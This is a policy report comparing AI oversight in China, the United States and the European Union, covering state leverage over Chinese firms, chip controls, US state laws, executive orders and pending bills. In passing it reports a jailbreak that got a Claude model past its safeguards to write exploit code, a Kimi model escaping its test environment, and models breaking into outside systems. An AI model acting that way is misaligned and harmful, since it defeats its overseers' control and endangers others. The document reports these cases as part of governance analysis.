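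CAICT's testing reflects similar priorities. Its safety benchmark had covered topics such as "appeal for power", but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT put considerable work into assessing cyberattack risks, testing 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

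The ranking is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and it scored the likelihood as low before the incidents of summer 2026. The same method could well give a higher rank now that TC260 has recorded models breaking into outside systems. CAICT also answers to a different ministry from the CAC, so the regulator may not share its view.

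The skeptics are right about the law, but their view of where policy is heading has less support in the record since 2024. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 thought China's leaders were considering AI safety but had not made up their minds about it. Xi's speech two months later suggests they have since agreed on the danger, though not on what developers must do about it.

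### What would settle it

The quickest way to tell whether China will make developers address loss of control is to see whether TC260 changes the assessment they already carry out before filing. Without a new law, TC260 could add checks for resistance to shutdown, deception of testers and unauthorized access to other systems. A company that wanted to launch a chatbot would have to take those checks seriously at once. If the standards that Bloomberg reported turn out to have no connection to filing, most developers could ignore them.

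Unreleased models are harder to regulate under the current rules. Requiring companies to test a powerful model during training, or before staff use it internally, would take a new regulation or the AI law. If the government's draft of that law includes something like Zhou's suspension power, that will show that Beijing wants to be able to stop a developer for reasons other than content. A smaller step would be to require companies to report incidents such as Kimi K3's escape from its test environment.

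One enforcement case would be stronger evidence than a fourth version of the Framework. For example, the CAC could refuse to file a popular model, or suspend one, because its developer could not show that people can control it. Outsiders might not hear of a refusal, however, because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

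## How far does the Chinese state steer private AI companies?

The Chinese government can block almost any big commercial move by a private AI company, such as a stock market listing, a sale to foreigners or a large order of chips. It has much less say over which models the company builds. Claim 1 of the race framing, that a state steers its developers, is therefore only partly true of China. The best evidence comes from cases where a company and the government wanted different things.

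### The campaign of 2020–2022

Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020 and raise about $37 billion, which would have been the largest listing in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Officials summoned Ma, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power.

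Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) the following month.

In both cases the regulators cited financial risk, monopoly and the handling of personal data, not AI. But the law professor Angela Zhang, in a 2022 article that Abiri cites, argued that Beijing also used the campaign to push internet companies towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to their move into AI, since American internet companies moved into it just as eagerly without one. The campaign also cost Chinese technology shares a large part of their value, and by the spring of 2022 the leadership was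 promising to support the same companies.

### Small shareholdings and party committees

State bodies sometimes buy a very small stake, often called a "golden share", that gives them special rights in a company. In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which let it appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote that director, but officials learn the company's plans early and can object before it acts. The subsidiary runs ByteDance's apps in China, and ByteDance says the stake doesn't affect its business abroad.

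The Communist Party also expects any company with three or more party members to have a party organization, and company law requires the employer to support the organization's activities. In April 2018 regulators closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly, promised to strengthen party work among the staff and said ByteDance would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

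Both tools are well suited to controlling what an app shows its users, but there is little public evidence that officials have used either to decide what a developer trains. Jeffrey Ding complains in *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that China watchers read one article about party committees and consider the question settled.

### Guidance on foreign chips

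Chinese developers want Nvidia chips, while the government wants to build up domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. Officials have mostly handled this conflict through informal guidance, which they can change within days.

Chinese authorities repeatedly intervened in companies' chip purchases in 2026. In January they asked some companies to halt orders for the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000. Soon afterwards, the authorities reportedly limited purchases to special cases (The Decoder, *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*, 2026). But by the end of January, they had approved purchases of more than 400,000 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together, according to TRT World's *China approves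 first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

The United States later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July the Chinese government was planning to let the largest AI companies import fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what they had requested. The companies could use them only for training, and only on public data, and would use Chinese processors to answer users' queries. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) calls this a "just enough" policy, which keeps developers training without letting Nvidia crowd out domestic chipmakers.

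The companies clearly gave way, since they wanted far more chips than they bought. They could instead rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, but Washington restricted this in November 2026. Nvidia also stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The American rules seem to have redirected more spending than Beijing's guidance had. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is now considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Moonshot warned that without overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. No Chinese safety rule has delayed a developer's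 releases by that much.

### Permission to travel

Government agencies have also begun to restrict foreign travel by top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), people whose work the agencies consider strategically important need approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers are asking researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek. China has long had similar rules for executives of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

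By September 2026, the spouses and children of some restricted staff also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Newtalk's *Afraid They'll All Run to America?* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, says that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted staff.

The state is writing its informal practice into law. Since September 15, officials have been able to impose exit bans on citizens who violated technology export rules and endangered industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The CAC said people with legitimate reasons to travel had nothing to worry about. Outbound investment rules in force since July also restrict companies from sending technical staff to work abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs'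 *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

These limits keep knowledge in China, but they don't tell a researcher at DeepSeek what to work on.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. The startup behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for a reported $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would close its operations in China.

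In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus against rules on technology exports and outbound investment. In March the authorities barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country, according to Rallies' *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Manus Acquisition Citing Security Concerns*. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase on April 27 and ordered everyone involved to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the order was one line long and gave no reasons. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law.

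Meta undid the purchase, although it had already started building Manus's technology into its chatbots. By June it had cut its operational and data links with the startup (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus announced in August that it would be independent again and would delete some of the data users had created since the sale (China Daily, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). The founders were back in charge by September. The company's ownership was still unsettled, with Tencent under discussion as the largest shareholder (China Money Network, 2026, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*).

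The Manus case is the clearest recent example of the state's power to stop a private company from doing something. The state intervened even though the startup had left China, the buyer was one of the world's richest companies, and the deal was already complete. But the government did not take Manus over or change its product.

The case may still make other startups more dependent on the state. According to ChinAI, founders in Hangzhou told the *New York Times* in 2025 that they could either take government funding and build for the Chinese market, or raise enough money on their own to open offices somewhere like Singapore and look for foreign investors. The second option now looks much riskier. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders and says the planning agency will examine foreign investment in the country's AI companies much more closely.

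### State money at DeepSeek

DeepSeek developed without state investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from a hedge fund, and it took no outside money until June 2026, well over a year after R1 made it famous. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Liang supplied a controlling share of the money (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

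State money came into DeepSeek with its next funding round, later in 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that company records list the state-owned phone operators China Mobile and China Telecom alongside private investors such as Tencent and the venture firm IDG Capital.

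The state therefore bought into a company that had already succeeded. DeepSeek has not published the terms, so outsiders don't know whether the state investors received special rights like those at ByteDance. Liang was setting the company's direction before they joined. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that DeepSeek would keep pursuing AGI.

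### Who builds the models

Filing records give a broader picture than one famous company does. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, examined more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025. That total is much larger than the number of entries in the register of chatbots and similar services because it includes the older filings for deep synthesis algorithms.

The generative AI filings show who offers a service, where and since when. Qian separated companies that had developed a model, either from scratch or by adapting an open one, from those that had only deployed someone else's, then compared private companies with state-owned enterprises, universities, government bodies and state media. The deep synthesis filings describe individual functions, such as generating video or speech, and Qian used them to see what the leading developers were building.

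Private companies have dominated the development and deployment of AI models since 2023, though state bodies have become more active. China Mobile had three models of its own, China Telecom five and the computer maker Inspur seven. Many public institutions built specialized models. Engineers at Tongji University, for instance, made CivilGPT for their own discipline, and public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants.

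The leading private developers were also building different things. Only a minority, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, concentrated on large, general-purpose text models. Alibaba's filings leaned towards online shopping and Tencent's towards entertainment. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu all offered "virtual humans" that can host live sales broadcasts. A central plan to beat the United States to the most capable model would probably have produced less variety.

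Qian describes gaps in the records. They list families of models instead of individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry. They leave out military work, models that companies use only internally and services offered abroad. A simple count of the entries also gives a hospital's chatbot the same weight as DeepSeek.

Private ownership does not rule out state direction, which is the biggest problem for claim 1. ByteDance is a private company in these records, but its main Chinese subsidiary has a state-appointed director. Qian's findings are good evidence against a single state-run project, but weaker evidence that officials leave private companies alone, because a filing does not record why a company built what it did.

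### Cities that compete for developers

Much of the public money comes from local governments, which compete with one another. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for getting a model through filing from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for certain foundation models, the general models that other products are built on. Several local governments also offer vouchers for computing power.

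Subsidies can matter a great deal to a small company. MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, said it spent about $535,000 renting the computing power to train its M1 model, less than Xuhui's highest reward. The same sum is trivial for DeepSeek or Alibaba, so subsidies influence companies far from the frontier most.

The competition also favors rich places. Five provinces and cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for more than 80 percent of the development and deployment in Qian's data. Local officials cite the number of models in their area as a sign of success, which gives them a reason to pay for filings of little value. Some companies may simply be choosing the best offer. It is hard to describe this as one state steering its developers, since a company that dislikes one city's terms can try another city.

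### How companies get rules changed

Companies also influence the rules. In April 2023 the CAC published its first draft of the Interim Measures, which would have required developers to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. No one could guarantee that for text collected from the internet. The final version, adopted that July, required them only to take "effective measures" to improve the data on those points. It also added the exemption for models that companies do not offer to the public.

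The national standard for testing chatbots changed in a similar way. According to ChinAI, an early version required developers to keep a blacklist of data sources they could never train on, and later drafts dropped the blacklist.

Besides industry pressure, other government bodies probably influenced these changes. The CAC wrote the 2023 draft alone, but it issued the final text with six other bodies, including the planning agency and the science ministry, whose jobs include helping the industry grow. Companies that object to a rule can therefore often find allies inside the government.

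The draft rules on AI companions provoked a similar argument in December 2025. Companies could already use people's conversations for training by default, as long as users could reach the opt-out setting within four clicks. Article 15 of the draft would have required separate consent instead. Chen He, who manages data compliance at a large Chinese securities firm, called the draft's obligations very high and expected AI companies to object collectively. Chen pointed out that good training data is scarce and that conversations help developers improve their models. If ByteDance's Doubao asked for permission as soon as a user opened it, many people would presumably refuse.

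Chen expected the final text to differ significantly from the draft, as it had in 2023, but the final rules kept the draft's duty to ensure safety throughout a service's life. Chen's commentary is good evidence that people in business criticize the CAC's drafts openly, but it doesn't prove that they got the changes they wanted this time.

Alibaba and Tencent went further and refused to give data on customers' loans to a national credit-scoring scheme, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Ding cites. But in September 2021, during the campaign against technology companies, Ant's consumer lending service said it had begun to share credit data with the central bank. Companies seem able to resist an official request as long as it has little political backing.

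### Is the leniency deliberate?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang argues that the Chinese government is deliberately lenient with AI companies. Chinese AI laws look strict but offer the public little protection. Their main effect is to show companies, investors and local officials that the government wants the industry to grow, and to coordinate their efforts. The leniency may give Chinese developers a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Zhang also warns that regulators who wait too long may face a serious accident.

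Considerable evidence fits this account. The CAC's campaigns rarely end in large fines for leading AI developers, and Beijing officials help companies through the filing process. One of the experts who explained the Supreme People's Court's guidance on AI said that failing to develop would be the greatest danger.

But Beijing has also held up its developers' chip orders, restricted their researchers' travel, canceled a $2 billion sale and made every public chatbot pass a test on political content. It accepted harm to its own companies in these cases because it cared more about self-sufficiency, preventing technology leaks or controlling information than about their success. Zhang's argument therefore fits consumer protection and safety much better than the rest of AI policy.

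Even there, the leniency may not be a strategy. Regulators may be short of staff and good tests, or ministries may have settled on the weakest rule they could all accept. Outside observers can't distinguish either from deliberate restraint. A case in which the CAC had proof of a dangerous fault in a leading model and chose not to act would strongly support Zhang's argument, but no such case is public.

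### What the government leaves to companies

The government has the most power over companies when they need something it can withhold quickly and without giving reasons, such as imported chips, foreign buyers, passports, a stock listing or access to the Chinese public. State funding and political signals work more slowly, and companies such as DeepSeek have succeeded before receiving much of either.

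Chinese AI companies mostly decide for themselves how large a model to train, when to release it, whether to publish its weights and how thoroughly to test it for dangers other than unacceptable content. In the cases above, no official stepped in out of concern that a model could help someone build a weapon or might escape human control.

They could use the same powers for that purpose. For example, the planning agency could make a developer's share of imported chips depend on safety tests, and a company that needed the chips would probably comply. For now, a Chinese developer that cuts its safety testing is usually making its own choice, more likely for market or financial reasons than because of an order from Beijing.

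## How does the United States oversee its AI developers?

An American developer can train and release a frontier model without any government's permission. Three states have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but federal safety testing is voluntary. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to take its two newest models offline three days after their release. The federal government can evidently force a developer to withdraw a model, but it has no settled rules for doing so, and Congress is still debating what those rules should be.

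### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to cover only frontier models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. A catastrophic risk is a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. For example, the model might help someone build a biological weapon, or itself carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. The definition also covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (Mayer Brown, 2025). California therefore has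 a binding law on loss of control, which China lacks.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on a new model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments before releasing it, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. After a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the developer's incident report must include the date, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of the model.

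The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the public will get an anonymized summary each year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. That is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share of Google's.

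New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold as California's law. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that operates in both states will probably follow New York's deadline, since it would gain little from the extra 12 days California allows.

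Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which will be annual from 2028. Without an auditor, officials depend mostly on the company or a whistleblower to learn whether a developer follows its own framework.

All three laws are binding, but none of them requires a developer to get approval before a release. California also lets each company choose the risk thresholds in its framework. A developer that set lax thresholds, published them and kept to them would probably comply with the law.

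### Federal orders and voluntary tests

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, a policy document from July 2025, placed no duties on developers. It recommended removing rules that slow AI development and steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also gave CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

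In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. SB 53 came into force three weeks after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

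CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CAISI does not block releases, although the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* suggests that its reviews could affect how and when a model comes out.

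The White House came close to making tests compulsory in May 2026. A draft executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the administration scrapped it after weeks of internal conflict. On June 2 Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order:

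- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on classified tests of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software.
- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
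- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order specifies that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no penalty for a developer that stays out. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, still describes the order as a considerable change, because the government now has an organized way to examine models before release. The order does create that process, but only for cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and poor at hacking would not qualify.

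Officials finished the framework in August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Only participating companies receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order made the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework itself. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the framework covers, or whether a company has withheld one.

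On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A task force can coordinate how agencies use their existing powers, but it can't create new legal duties for developers.

### How Commerce took two models offline

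One of those existing powers had already proved stronger than the voluntary framework. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).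 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Reuters, 2026). The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic disputes how dangerous the jailbreak was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

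Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on Fable. By then Anthropic had voluntarily promised the government earlier access to its models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. It made these commitments just after the government had taken its best products off the market. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

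The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if someone "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code, and that the Commerce Department had said that potential access is not a release. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting a huge number of its answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules don't restrict ordinary software in the same way just because someone could reverse engineer it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

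The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes an "ad hoc regulatory regime" and reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms at any time. The order that disclaimed any licensing requirement and the letter that imposed one under a different law came ten days apart.

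### Who could stop a release under the new bills?

Congress could replace this improvised oversight with a law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary* describes. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

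Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. No text was public, so *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft using accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

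| Proposal | Who could stop a release | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | A court, if a federal or state attorney general asks for an injunction | The developer broke the bill's rules on safety frameworks and reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for an order of up to 45 days |
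| Senate draft (September) | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | The model is unsafe; negotiators had not settled the extent of the power |
| Anthropic's bill (October) | A court, if the government asks it to | Catastrophic risk is imminent |

The biggest practical difference is that the FRONTIER Act keeps a model offline while its developer contests the order. Under Anthropic's bill, the government has to persuade a court before it can stop anything, and a developer could publish a model's weights in the meantime. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker. Amodei has since gone further than his company's bill. In November, he called for the government to have the power to block risky training as part of a plan to pace development.

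The FRONTIER Act limits the Secretary's orders. A final order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, and the developer can then go to federal court. But while an order is in force, it can restrict training and internal use as well as release, and violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

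Lutnick probably could not have justified the June letter under this bill. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model would materially contribute to the harm. If Anthropic's tests were right, weaker models could already do what the Amazon jailbreak got Fable to do, so Fable would have contributed little. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated reason was use by foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary might still be able to use export controls in the same way.

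The FRONTIER Act also improves on California's definition of a large developer. A company qualifies if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The bill would therefore cover a well-funded startup that trains powerful models before it sells much, which California's revenue test would miss. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". If its experts concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

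In return, states would lose much of their role. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from placing new duties on developers in areas that California, New York and Illinois laws cover. The June draft would have gone further, overriding all state laws specifically about AI development for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group still objects and adds that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would also override state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part of its text.

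None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Cruz canceled a Senate committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety, and senators were still arguing in September over who should run the safety tests. Opponents warn that regulation would help China, but disagreements among supporters of a law have also delayed it.

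### Lawsuits and defense contracts

American developers can also be sued when a product harms someone, even without a special AI law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at that stage and let most of the case go ahead. The two sides settled in January 2026, by which time Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, though how much the lawsuits contributed is unclear.

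Such cases can force a company to change a product within months. They are much less useful against catastrophic risks, because a case can begin only after someone has been harmed, and developers can learn little from them about how to test a model that people might lose control of.

The government also pressures developers as a customer, and in Anthropic's case it wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for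 sabotage, and it can keep other defense contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon blocked much of the government's action, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The company was still contesting the designation when Trump signed his June order, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026).

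The dispute shows that Washington has commercial power over a developer, but not that this power can make the developer change its policies. Anthropic kept its restrictions and accepted the loss of government business. A company with less private revenue might have dropped them. Because a competitor was ready to take over the work, the Pentagon could get much of what it wanted even though Anthropic kept its restrictions.

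### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, according to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

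In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study how AI models behave or work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, but it doesn't decide their conclusions.

This improves on testing a finished model for a few weeks, because people who work inside a developer can see how it makes decisions and what it does with unreleased models. CAISI's release tests and California's public reports would not necessarily reveal these things. METR can also compare the two companies, as far as its agreements allow.

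Anthropic likens its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, because they are there by law, while METR's access depends on agreements with the companies it examines. An assessor that wants to keep its access therefore has some reason to be selective about which objections it presses. The companies' redaction rights are a smaller problem if they use them only for security details and trade secrets, but readers can't easily check that.

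### Is consent enough?

The best argument for the American mix is that people with the right expertise can act quickly. The NSA knows attack methods that it could never describe in a public regulation, and it can update its tests as models improve. When Commerce, CAISI and Anthropic responded to the Fable jailbreak, they put a new safeguard in place in less than three weeks. A legislature would have needed months just to hold hearings. China's chatbot test shows the weakness of a fixed list, since its 31 risks still don't include knowledge of weapons.

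Voluntary cooperation can also reveal more than the law requires. No American statute makes a developer give outsiders an employee's access to its work, and a company may speak more openly to assessors who can't fine it. State laws require some disclosure from companies that would prefer to make none.

However, these measures set a low minimum. The state laws require developers to describe and report risks, while the federal framework covers only cyber capabilities. No binding American rule sets a level of biological or loss-of-control risk at which a developer must withhold a model. Officials could try an export order, but it would have to be based on who uses the model, and it would not help if people lost control of a model inside the developer's own offices.

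Consent is also least reliable when it matters most. Suppose a developer is days from a release, a competitor is about to launch a better model, and government testers ask for three more weeks. The developer can refuse without breaking the order. It may decide to wait because officials could retaliate with an export letter or a canceled contract. But it would then be cooperating out of fear of an unpredictable response, and companies without political allies in Washington face a greater risk of retaliation.

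Flexibility is a good reason to keep the details of tests out of legislation, but a much weaker reason to leave participation optional, since Congress could require developers to submit to testing and let experts choose the tests. Anthropic came to a similar view after its models returned, asking for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". The company has an interest in binding its competitors too, but its models had also just been unavailable for nearly three weeks under a system without such rules.

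## How does the European Union oversee AI developers?

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties come from the AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them or make them withdraw one. By early December it had done neither, but it was reportedly preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic.

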